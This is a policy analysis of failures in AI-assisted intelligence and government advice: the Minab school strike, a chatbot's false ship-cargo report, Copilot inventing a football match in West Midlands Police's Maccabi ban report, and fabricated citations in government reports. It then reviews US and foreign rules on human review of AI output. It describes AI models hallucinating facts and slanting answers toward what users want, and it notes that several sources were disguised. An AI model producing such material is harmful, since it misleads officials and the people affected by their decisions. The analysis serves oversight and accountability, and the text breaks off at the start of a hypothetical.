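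An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. According to the New York Times, the military was using seven-year-old imagery.

These weaknesses predate the military's use of AI to select targets. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

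American commanders must distinguish military sites from civilian ones when deciding whether to strike a target, but "target vetting", which tests the intelligence behind the target, is optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

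CNN's account of the strike, as Report relays it, differs in saying that American commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Both accounts could be true if commanders knew that their data was old but did not know that this particular building was a school. Linking the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, but it would not have helped if commanders were prepared to disregard the warnings they did receive.

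### AI's part in the strike

None of this shows that AI chose the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war within Palantir's military platform, the Maven Smart System. The article's headline connects AI target selection with the missed note, but the article gives no evidence that Claude suggested the school. The senators' letter refers to public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in the Minab strike, but Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

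AI could have contributed in either of two ways. It might have proposed the school as a target because the database listed it as a naval facility, which investigators should be able to confirm or rule out from the system's logs. Or it might have made the list so long that people could not check every entry properly. If vetting a target takes two hours, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, or four ten-hour days for 50 people. Even if a person had added the school to the list, checking the other 999 targets could have left too little time to find the mistake. Investigators could not detect this from logs of Claude's suggestions, so they would also have to find out how long people spent on each target.

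AI may also have made no difference. The database entry was wrong, so a planner working without AI could have picked the same building.

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from the strike and want more AI. They suggest that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This is a good idea. If the map showed a school where the database showed a naval facility, a reviewer could check recent imagery, perhaps in minutes. Software would also check the nine-hundredth target as thoroughly as the first. The tool would be worth having even if most of its alerts were wrong, because dismissing a false alarm would take little time and catching a school could save a hundred lives.

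The software would still have limits. Real bases can contain clinics and schools, so reviewers might receive hundreds of alerts and start dismissing them. An adversary could label a barracks as a school on a public map. Some schools will not appear on the map, and a hurried reviewer may treat the lack of an alert as proof that a target is military. The military could measure these problems by running the software on old target lists that contain known mistakes.

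The Minab case is a stronger argument for linking the databases than for buying more advanced software, because an analyst had noticed the change years earlier. It does not support using a language model to suggest more targets, which would give reviewers more to check. A tool that searches for reasons to remove buildings from the target list would reduce the risk of acting on old data.

### The failed checks compared

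| | Iraq estimate | Ship report | School strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Iraq did not have the weapons | The cargo was not nuclear components | The naval facility had become a school |
| Where the error entered | Sources and analysis, then growing certainty in the summaries | The chatbot's answer about the manifest | A database entry that nobody updated |
| Which check failed | Vetting of sources and review between agencies | The analyst's own check, and any review before release | Repeated reviews of the building, and possibly target vetting |
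| What stopped it | Nothing before the invasion | A closer look just before the boarding | Nothing before the strike |
| What AI contributed | Nothing | The wrong answer and a convincing format | Unknown for this target |

In the Iraq and Minab cases, someone in the government already had information that should have raised doubts. Energy Department specialists doubted the centrifuge theory, the Pentagon's human intelligence service knew that one defector was a fabricator, and an analyst had spotted the changes at the school. The agencies needed a better way to get those doubts to the people relying on the claims. Ordinary software could do part of this job. If every assessment listed its sources in a searchable form, the software could automatically alert the author of each assessment that used the defector's reports when a fabrication notice was issued.

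Passing on dissent or looking for old warnings would not have helped with the ship, because nobody is known to have had the right answer until officials looked into the report. To find it, somebody had to go back to the manifest and the intercepts.

The ship report also seems to have needed far fewer people than the Iraq estimate, which went through several agencies and in which specialists who disagreed left written objections that a careful reader could find. If CNN's account is right, one analyst with a chatbot produced a report convincing enough to start a military operation. AI may have removed the steps at which a linguist, a weapons expert or an editor would once have handled the text and perhaps questioned it.

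The ship report was easier to correct than the Iraq estimate. It rested on a single claim that officials could check against documents, and they reversed it within hours of a possible boarding. The Iraq estimate rested on many claims and several agencies had endorsed it, so discrediting one defector would not have been enough to overturn it. An AI error may therefore spread faster than an institutional one but be easier to undo, provided that someone checks for it.

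### How often this happens

If CNN's sources are right, the ship report shows that a chatbot's mistake can get as far as a boarding party, but not how often such mistakes occur. Journalists tend to hear about secret errors that frightened somebody enough to talk. They are unlikely to hear about AI-assisted reports that identified a cargo correctly, and no source can tell them that a report is false if everyone still believes it.

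One of CNN's sources said this was not the only hallucination of its kind in the intelligence community. Știrile ProTV adds that several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are useful warnings from people close to the work, but they don't establish how many such hallucinations there have been.

Even an exact count of serious errors would have to be compared with the total number of AI-assisted reports. Twenty errors in 1,000 reports would be 2 per cent, while twenty in 100,000 would be 0.02 per cent. If analysts working without AI made serious errors in 1 per cent of their reports, AI would have doubled the error rate in the first case and cut it by 98 per cent in the second.

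The senators asked investigators to find out whether there had been other significant failures that the government had not disclosed. That would lengthen the list of cases but would not show how often failures occur. Inspectors with full access could estimate error rates by drawing random samples of reports written with and without AI, on similar subjects and from the same months. Specialists would recheck each report against its original sources without knowing which group it came from. To have a good chance of telling a 2 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent one, the inspectors would need about 2,300 reports of each kind.

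## Civilian cases: false material in advice to public authorities

Mistakes in civilian advice are easier to reconstruct than the Chinese ship report, because inspectors, members of parliament and journalists can publish much of what they find. The most fully documented case involves West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham. In October 2025 the force advised a local safety group to exclude supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match. It then defended that advice in a report citing an earlier match that the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot had invented. Four reports written by or for governments in Australia, the United States and Canada in 2025 also cited works that do not exist.

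### How the invented match reached the safety group

Aston Villa were due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, where the police and other bodies give expert advice on public events, had to consider whether away fans could attend safely. For such events, British police appoint a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to plan the operation and bronze commanders to carry out parts of it.

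Guildford (2026), a letter to Parliament from Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, gives the dates. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain, and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted them in his plan, and the intelligence manager presented them at the first gold meeting on 17 September. The supposed match, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, then appeared in a written report for the safety group dated 23 October. A quick look at West Ham's past results would have disproved it, but the error went uncorrected for seven weeks, even though a football officer had searched Google on the same question.

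A chief inspector who attended the safety group's meetings told MPs that the police define information as anything available and intelligence as material that somebody has assessed (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Copilot's answer was information by this definition. The police inspectorate's review, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing the report. The safety group therefore received unassessed claims in a document from senior officers, who, as far as its members could tell, had presumably checked them.

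Most of the report's errors concerned Amsterdam, where serious disorder had broken out around Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024. Official Dutch accounts describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, then a violent and antisemitic response from some local people. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the police report.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
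| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
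| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

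The inspectorate traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. A month later, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) added that Copilot was the source of some of the key claims about Amsterdam. The MPs had seen confidential evidence of this and did not specify which claims.

At least one of the errors seems to have been human. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris. All seven claims about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans, look worse than the evidence did, whereas random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. A leading question to Copilot could have produced the same slant, since language models' answers tend to shift towards what users want, but the wording of the Amsterdam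 searches is not public.

### Whether AI changed the decision

The safety group heard from the police four times, and not every version included the false material.

| Date | What the police gave the group | False or AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | One error, about burning flags |
| 10 October | Letter to the chair | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
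| 16 October | Oral briefing, after which the group excluded away fans | The letter's errors did not recur |
| 24 October | Written report for a fresh look at the decision | The West Ham match and partly AI-generated claims about Amsterdam |

The invented match almost certainly did not cause the ban. The briefing on 16 October did not mention it. The silver commander had known of the supposed match since 5 September, but the force kept planning for away fans to attend until it spoke to Dutch police on 1 October and read official Dutch reports. The sentence about West Ham that the inspectorate quotes mentions no trouble, and a Maccabi match in London without incident would have been an argument for letting the fans in.

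The claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, because Guildford agreed with MPs that what the force learned from the Dutch police was the "tipping point". By 7 October the force had told the safety group that it preferred to have no away fans. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander's letter the next day gave one that came partly from Copilot. If an officer ran the search to answer the chair, AI provided arguments for a recommendation the force had already made.

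If an officer ran the Copilot search before 7 October, the results could have helped to form the recommendation. Cooke points out that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided on their advice, even if nobody repeated them at the meeting on 16 October. The chair had also received the letter six days before that meeting. A dated log of the force's Copilot searches would show which explanation is right.

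AI material may have mattered most in the decision to keep the ban. After the prime minister called the original decision wrong, the safety group met again on 24 October for what its chair described as a wholly fresh consideration. It now had a much more detailed written report than the earlier briefings, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the police had used the opportunity to harden their evidence to the point of making false claims. This may also explain a discrepancy between the official accounts. The police conduct watchdog, in IOPC (2026), says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, but the group had already excluded the fans eight days earlier, so the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban.

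An accurate report might still have led to a ban. The police had high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including a call for people in Birmingham to "arm themselves" before the match, and they remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. Keeping the visiting fans out is an obvious answer if they are the main danger, but evidence that they were in danger themselves would have given the safety group more reason to consider an escort, separate transport or extra officers. The police played down the danger to the visitors, so their errors could have distorted the group's choice even if an accurate report would also have led to a ban.

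### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both what the police advised and how strongly officers presented it. Before recommending the ban, the force heard little from the people most likely to disagree. It spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for the local community, and met local Jewish representatives only after making the recommendation.

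The force also had the information it needed to correct the error. Its officers had reviewed official Dutch reports stating that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan, but the force's written report reversed the roles of attacker and victim. This looks like organisation-wide selective adherence, because claims that fitted the officers' view were accepted while contrary evidence in the file had little effect. More sources would not have helped much unless someone was responsible for checking them against each other.

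The people meant to question the advice did not do much better. The safety group's chair asked for reasons, but its members did not probe the account of Amsterdam, although the events were on the public record. The elected police commissioner, Simon Foster, quoted at length to MPs from a Dutch report that contradicted the force, but said in the same session that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

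The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, then described the inspectorate's findings in stronger and more certain terms than its preliminary letter had used. *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Carey, 2026) reports her saying that the force had "sought only the evidence to support their desired position". Cooke had found that the force at first wanted to accommodate the fans, and he attributed its one-sided public statements to carelessness. He found no sign of antisemitism or malign intent. The MPs later came closer to Mahmood's view, concluding that the evidence "was selected partially in order to justify the ban", so her version may be defensible.

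### The chief constable's changing account

On 1 December 2025 an MP asked Guildford whether somebody had done an AI search and put the result in the report. He denied it and blamed "social media scraping", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot.

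Guildford said in his letter that he found out on 9 January, four months after the search. He wrote to the MPs on 12 January to correct his evidence. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him before the second hearing. It also concluded that others in the force knew by 6 January, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" for not finding out after MPs had asked him directly.

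His denial may have been more accurate about the force's policy than about its practice. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* reports that the committee's chair told the House of Commons the force was considering AI but had not yet authorised it. An employee who uses an unauthorised tool has a reason not to mention it, so a ban on AI can make its output harder to trace. An organisation can still forbid some tools, but it should ask authors how they found each important fact.

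Poor records made the errors harder to trace. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took handwritten notes, wrote them up in an email eight days later and threw the notes away. The inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had told him, so they could not clearly tell whether a statement had been misheard or added later. The West Midlands PCC's *Joint Audit Committee (JAC) Public Minutes* (2026) record that in March 2026 an official told the committee that none of the force's 18 information-management policies was adequate. The committee also heard at that meeting that the force was planning to reintroduce wider use of AI tools.

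Guildford retired on 16 January, two days after Mahmood said she had lost confidence in him. In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had reached no findings against any of them.

### Invented references in policy reports

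The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000 and was published by the department in July 2025. It credited a law professor with a book they had never written and included a false quotation from a judge. A revised version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, and the firm repaid the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not confirm that AI caused the errors, though this is very plausible.

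In the United States, a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 references did not appear to exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not admit using AI. The evidence that someone used it is strong, because The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

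The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such reports in one year. CBC found at least 15 apparently invented references in a plan for the province's schools. One was to a made-up film that appears in a university style guide as an example citation. The education department acknowledged possible errors in the references, but not the use of AI. The second report, a health workforce plan for which the province paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million, had at least four false references. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, but not to write the plan.

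| Report | Who exposed the errors | Time from publication to exposure | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | A University of Sydney law researcher, through the press | Under two months | Admitted, after exposure |
| US children's health report | NOTUS | One week | Inferred |
| Newfoundland schools plan | CBC | About two weeks | Inferred |
| Newfoundland health workforce plan | The Independent, a local news site | About six months | Admitted for some references |

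Nobody seems to have counted such errors systematically across government reports. The closest equivalent is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving AI-invented material, which had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. Courts are unusual because an opposing lawyer is paid to check the other side's references. Like the ship report, these four cases cannot show how common the problem is. To find out, researchers would have to check every reference in a random sample of government reports, including some from before 2022 for comparison, because people also get references wrong without AI.

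### False citations and false premises

After the errors came to light, the Australian department said that the substance of its review had not changed, and American health officials said the same about theirs. This can be true. For example, a report might cite an invented study for the claim that teenagers became more anxious during the pandemic, when a dozen real studies found the same thing. The author would have been careless and perhaps dishonest about what she read, but a minister who relied on the claim would not have been misled about teenagers.

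A false premise is worse, because the conclusion depends on it. If a health plan recommends recruitment bonuses based on an invented paper's finding that they are cost-effective, removing the paper removes the reason for spending the money. In Birmingham, the case against the away fans would have been just as strong without the false reference to a West Ham match, but much weaker without the false claims that hundreds of fans had attacked Muslims and thrown people into a river.

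The way an author corrects a false citation can show whether the claim came from a source. Chris Rudge, the researcher who exposed the errors in the Australian review, noticed that the revised version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Somebody may have written the claims first and looked for support afterwards, as the Birmingham police seem to have done with their letter of 10 October. A department that wants to defend its conclusions should therefore show what real evidence its authors had when they reached them.

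Checking that every reference exists would catch the less serious errors more reliably than the serious ones. The American report also cited a real review of antidepressants as evidence about psychotherapy, which the review did not cover, according to one of its authors. Software could quickly confirm that the review exists, but someone has to read it to find out that it does not support the claim.

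### Outside readers as a check

In all five cases, outsiders exposed the errors publicly before the responsible body acknowledged them. They could do this because they had information the writers lacked. Rudge was suspicious of the invented book because he knew the professor's field. NOTUS asked an epidemiologist about a paper attributed to her, which she had not written. The Sunday Times asked Dutch police about claims attributed to them, which the police did not recognise. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* says the newspaper had questioned the account of Amsterdam even earlier.

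The Birmingham errors came to light partly through luck, because somebody leaked a police report that was not meant for publication. The Sunday Times article appeared on 23 November, 17 days after the match. Deloitte could issue a corrected review, but the fans had already missed the match. Publication is therefore a good way to find errors, but it can prevent decisions based on them only if it happens well before the decision.

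Classified assessments have far fewer readers. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a false claim, the chance that at least one notices is over 99 per cent with 500 readers, but only 18 per cent with 20. Cleared readers may be much better placed than the public to notice, since many are specialists and some can look up the original reports. If each had a 10 per cent chance, 20 readers would catch the claim 88 per cent of the time. But this advantage disappears if they all assume that the author has already checked.

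Secrecy also keeps the text from people who would recognise an error, such as a foreign official misquoted in an intelligence assessment. The closest substitute is usually the person who supplied the evidence, such as the linguist who translated a call or the officer who met the source. An agency could send that person the sentence that relies on their report and ask whether it is right. In Birmingham, the police could have emailed their seven claims about Amsterdam to the Dutch commanders before 24 October.

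## What the rules require before AI-assisted analysis is passed on

American intelligence analysts must describe their sources, explain their doubts and consider other explanations before passing an assessment to a decision-maker. Congress ordered standards of this kind in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, according to a Belfer Center report (McMahon 2024). The standards were a response to human mistakes, and they suit AI-assisted analysis fairly well if the analyst has read the evidence herself, but they give her much less guidance if she has relied on AI to read it.

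### The nine tradecraft standards

Under Directive 203, a finished product should describe the quality of its sources and methods, explain its uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and analyse alternatives. It should also be relevant to the customer, make a clear argument, explain any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use visual material where that helps. A language model can do some of this well, such as putting the main message first, comparing a draft with last month's paper and turning a paragraph into a chart. The requirements about sources, uncertainty, evidence and alternatives are harder to meet when AI is used, and ODNI does not mention AI in any of them.

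Under the directive, analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of a source, such as its age, access, motives and the chance of deception. They should also identify the "methodologies" behind a judgement, so an analyst could reasonably conclude that she has to describe a translation model. But the listed factors suit human sources and collection equipment. A paper on an airfield could explain at length how well placed an engineer was to know about the runway, yet leave out that nobody had tested the translation tool on his dialect.

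The examples of what causes uncertainty include missing, old or scanty information and the nature of the issue, but they too omit errors that software made while processing the information. A draft can also meet the formal requirement by attaching "moderate confidence" to everything, which is close to what the models did in the wording tests.

A machine translation does not fit neatly into the directive's categories of evidence, assumption and judgement. "A contractor will extend the runway" looks like evidence because it came from an intercept, but it also contains the software's guess about what a word meant. Under the directive, when an assumption is the linchpin of an argument, the product should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. An analyst could treat an unchecked translation as such an assumption and write: "We assume that the software translated the call correctly.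 If it did not, the runway is unlikely to be for bombers." The existing rules allow this but do not clearly require it.

AI has made the requirement to analyse alternatives much easier to meet on paper. Writing three rival explanations might once have taken an analyst an afternoon, so including them was some evidence that she had thought about them. A model can add three in seconds, and if it has misread "resurface" as "extend", all three will share the error and be explanations for an extension that nobody is planning.

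A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes this standard more achievable, because software can test competing hypotheses at a scale people could not manage. That could well be true if the software returns to the original reports and the analyst reads what it finds. A reviewer can partly check whether this happened by asking the analyst which report is the strongest evidence against her main judgement.

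Each agency must already evaluate its products against the nine standards, and ODNI reports findings to Congress. These evaluations could become good evidence about AI-assisted analysis if agencies recorded which products AI had helped to write. Evaluators would also have to read the cited reports, because a model can produce prose that looks carefully sourced whether or not the sources support it.

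### Citing a machine

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the report. It should lead to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. This helps prevent false corroboration, because two papers based on the same intercept should then both cite it. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another.

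Citing the original source can also conceal an analyst's reliance on AI. If she reads only a model's summary of an intercept but cites the intercept itself, readers will assume that she relied on the original. Citing only the summary would disclose the model's role but leave readers one step further from the evidence. She should cite both, but the required citation details don't include the model's name or whether anyone checked its work. Agencies are supposed to refer new kinds of sources to ODNI so that it can consider issuing guidance.

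In December 2024, ODNI issued Standard 206-01, which covers open-source intelligence and public and commercial data, including services powered by AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, an independent website, writes that the standard explains how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, which Directives 203 and 206 do not. Babel Street, a company that sells intelligence software, gives an example of a source description that names the AI platform and quotes the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

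A recorded prompt lets a reviewer spot a leading question, but a model may answer the same prompt differently next month, so the agency should also record the answer and the model version. Directive 206 partly covers this by requiring agencies to preserve changeable or short-lived sources, such as chat session transcripts, for at least a year. The larger gap is in secret material, because Standard 206-01 covers open and commercial information but not a model's analysis of an intercept.

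In a crisis, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing and add the rest within 30 days. That is sensible when a unit is under fire and can't wait. But sourcing added later would not have helped with the Chinese ship, since forces were reportedly preparing to board before anyone examined the report closely. Directive 206 also covers only the types of analytic product that each agency lists, and a report that simply passed on the contents of a ship's manifest may not have been a listed type.

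### Telling the reader, and rejecting the answer

The most directly relevant American rule is Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed it three days before President Trump took office. His administration later made technical amendments to reflect new executive orders on diversity programmes.

Under the directive, agencies must tell recipients of intelligence data when AI produced or "substantially influenced" it, for example with a watermark. Staff must be able to review and challenge AI findings, and reject or replace them when appropriate. Agencies must audit their tools and, as far as practicable, keep a trail from a tool's input data to its output. They must also design and deploy AI so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206.

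"Substantially influenced" has no definition. A model that drafted the whole text obviously qualifies. A filter that chose which 400 of 40,000 documents the analysts read should probably qualify too, since a different filter might have led them to a different conclusion. But many analysts would not think the filter had influenced the text. It is also unclear whether "data" includes a finished assessment for the president or only the material that agencies pass to one another.

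Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as when a tool's name would reveal which language or code an agency can now read. But disclosing that software translated a call usually reveals much less than the call itself, so an agency that often relies on this exception for readers with full clearance should have to explain why.

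Free public chatbots are exempt from all of these rules except those on risk management, provided no agency has modified them and staff use them lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. Under Directive 505, an analyst who used the free version of a chatbot to summarise Iranian newspapers would not have to tell readers, but she might have to if her agency paid for the same model. The exemption spares agencies from auditing products they don't control, but whether an agency paid for the tool doesn't affect whether the summary is right.

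The directive also requires a central register of AI models. If someone finds a fault in a model, the register should help show which other agencies use it. But it would not show which sentences in which assessments came from that model, so an agency could withdraw a faulty translation tool and still not know whom to warn about the tool's past mistakes.

### Orders that changed in 2026

Directive 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices from two documents that President Trump has since rescinded. The first was the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as NSM-25 that President Biden issued that October. The second, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), accompanied the memorandum and required AI systems to perform well enough for officials to trust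 them. It also barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. No other American text discussed here addresses wholly machine-written assessments so directly.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That almost certainly ended the 2024 framework too. The intelligence community's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed it in July, but this looks more like a delay in updating the page than a decision to keep the framework. Directive 505 probably remains in force, because its legal authority comes from acts of Congress and an older executive order, and the Federation of American Scientists still listed it among intelligence directives in July. But an agency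 can no longer be sure which minimum practices the directive requires.

NSPM-11 called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September, but none appears to have become public by early October. The memorandum also set a 3 October deadline for common testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations.

Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who also ran the aircraft experiments with Kahn, finds more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders accountable but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. In the same piece, Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*,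 also sees a more careful approach. But the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

Neither these readings nor the memorandum covers over-confidence in much depth. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A drafting model could meet that definition by producing a complete report in the right format every time, even if it called every event "likely". The new testing methods should therefore also cover calibration and the loss of caveats, which the memorandum does not mention.

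Congress has also focused on the tools. Under the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set risk-based testing standards, and agencies must have rules for documenting outside tools and artificial training data. Laws are harder to undo than memoranda such as NSM-25, which lasted only 19 months. Nguyen wants Congress to write NSPM-11's main assurance and accountability rules into defence and intelligence legislation to make them a clear and credible commitment.

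The Pentagon's January 2026 AI acceleration strategy is mainly about adoption. Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced it, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Indian Express reports that the strategy would give AI tools to the department's three million personnel "at all classification levels".

The department has been more careful about software. Under a rule that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for safety or security. Each project must also record the models and versions it used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under a similar rule for intelligence, analysts would treat AI-written sentences as unverified, a person would approve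 any that supported a key judgement, and the agency would record the model. Such a rule would be easy to write but harder to enforce, because a faulty judgement may go unnoticed for years, whereas programmers can often find faulty code by running it.

| American text | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directives 203 and 206 | Intelligence agencies; 206 covers only listed types of product | In force |
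| Standard 206-01 | Intelligence agencies, when they cite open or commercial material | In force |
| Directive 505 | Intelligence agencies, with exemptions for some tools | Probably in force, with its minimum practices in doubt |
| NSM-25 and its framework | National security agencies | Rescinded |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | In force, but the policy it ordered is not public |
| Title 50, §3334m | The director of national intelligence and the agencies | In force |
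| January 2026 strategy | The Pentagon | In force |

### What counts as human review

Many of these rules depend on a person checking the AI's output, often called having a "human in the loop". Hindustan Times reports that one of CNN's sources, speaking about AI in targeting, said there was "no real guidance" on how this check would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Directive 505 has a similar weakness for analysis, because it requires that staff be able to reject an AI finding but does not require anyone to spend time looking for a reason to.

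Under a loose definition, the ship report had people in the loop from start to finish. But according to CNN, no one compared the claim about the cargo with the evidence until the last moment.

A reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a draft. For a translated call, that is the recording or a transcript in the original language, with the sentences that depend on it marked in the draft. If she sees only the draft, she can check its grammar and logic but not whether the contractor on the call said "extend".

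She also needs the knowledge to use what she sees. An officer with 20 years' experience of air defence cannot check a translation from a language she doesn't speak. If she signs it anyway, it gains the authority of her rank but no new evidence. She could still help by sending the recording to a linguist and checking whether the reported runway would be long enough for a bomber. It would also help her to know the tool's usual errors, such as confusing planned work with finished work.

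She also needs enough time, because reviews that are too short, like those in the office whose drafts tripled, leave claims unchecked. She should be able to hold the paper back because she has not finished, without having to prove that it is wrong. Otherwise, when the deadline is tight, the paper will usually be released before she has finished checking it.

An agency can check its approval record for signs that reviewers are approving drafts without properly checking them. Suppose 2 per cent of AI drafts contain a serious error, and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row without changing any. About ten faulty drafts have probably gone out with her approval. If nobody knows the error rate, the same record could mean that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Planting a few known errors in the drafts would help the agency tell which.

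Agencies sometimes have good reason to skip review. The machine-generated imagery products that Whitworth describes go out without human involvement and are labeled to show this. A commander who reads that label may be less misled than one who receives a report that a person approved in 30 seconds, because the approval gives the false impression that someone checked the report.

### Civilian rules and other countries

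The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 governs AI in American federal systems outside national security. Its strictest requirements, which include testing and human oversight, apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Under NSPM-11, the national security policy should be as consistent with these rules as appropriate. Even if officials copied the rules into that policy in full, they might not cover an AI-drafted assessment that was only one of several things a president considered.

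Canada's rules are also about decisions. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades government systems by their impact, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. It excludes national security systems and covers administrative decisions about the people and businesses a department serves. The directive therefore protects someone whom software might wrongly refuse a benefit, but it does not cover an AI-drafted paper advising a minister to abolish that benefit for everyone. One reason for the difference is that the person refused has a legal claim, while the minister answers to Parliament and voters. But voters cannot judge whether the advice was sound if nobody knows how officials produced it.

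Britain has no public equivalent of Directive 505 for its intelligence analysts, and under PHIA's standards those analysts decide when to tell a minister about the use of AI. Civil servants in other fields can use the government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, which calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is guidance, so departing from it is not in itself illegal.

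British departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but they may withhold information for reasons such as national security. The records describe tools, not individual papers, so a reader might learn that a department uses Consult to sort responses but not whether anyone checked its ranking before a minister saw it.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. A system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement can fall under the act. The exclusion exists partly because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. It is a pity, though, because the act has one of the more useful legal descriptions of human oversight. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able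 to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. These duties had not yet taken effect in October 2026. An intelligence agency could adopt the same wording voluntarily, but it would still have to specify how much time and evidence the reviewer gets.

### An invented assessment

Suppose an American intelligence agency is about to send this paragraph to the White House:

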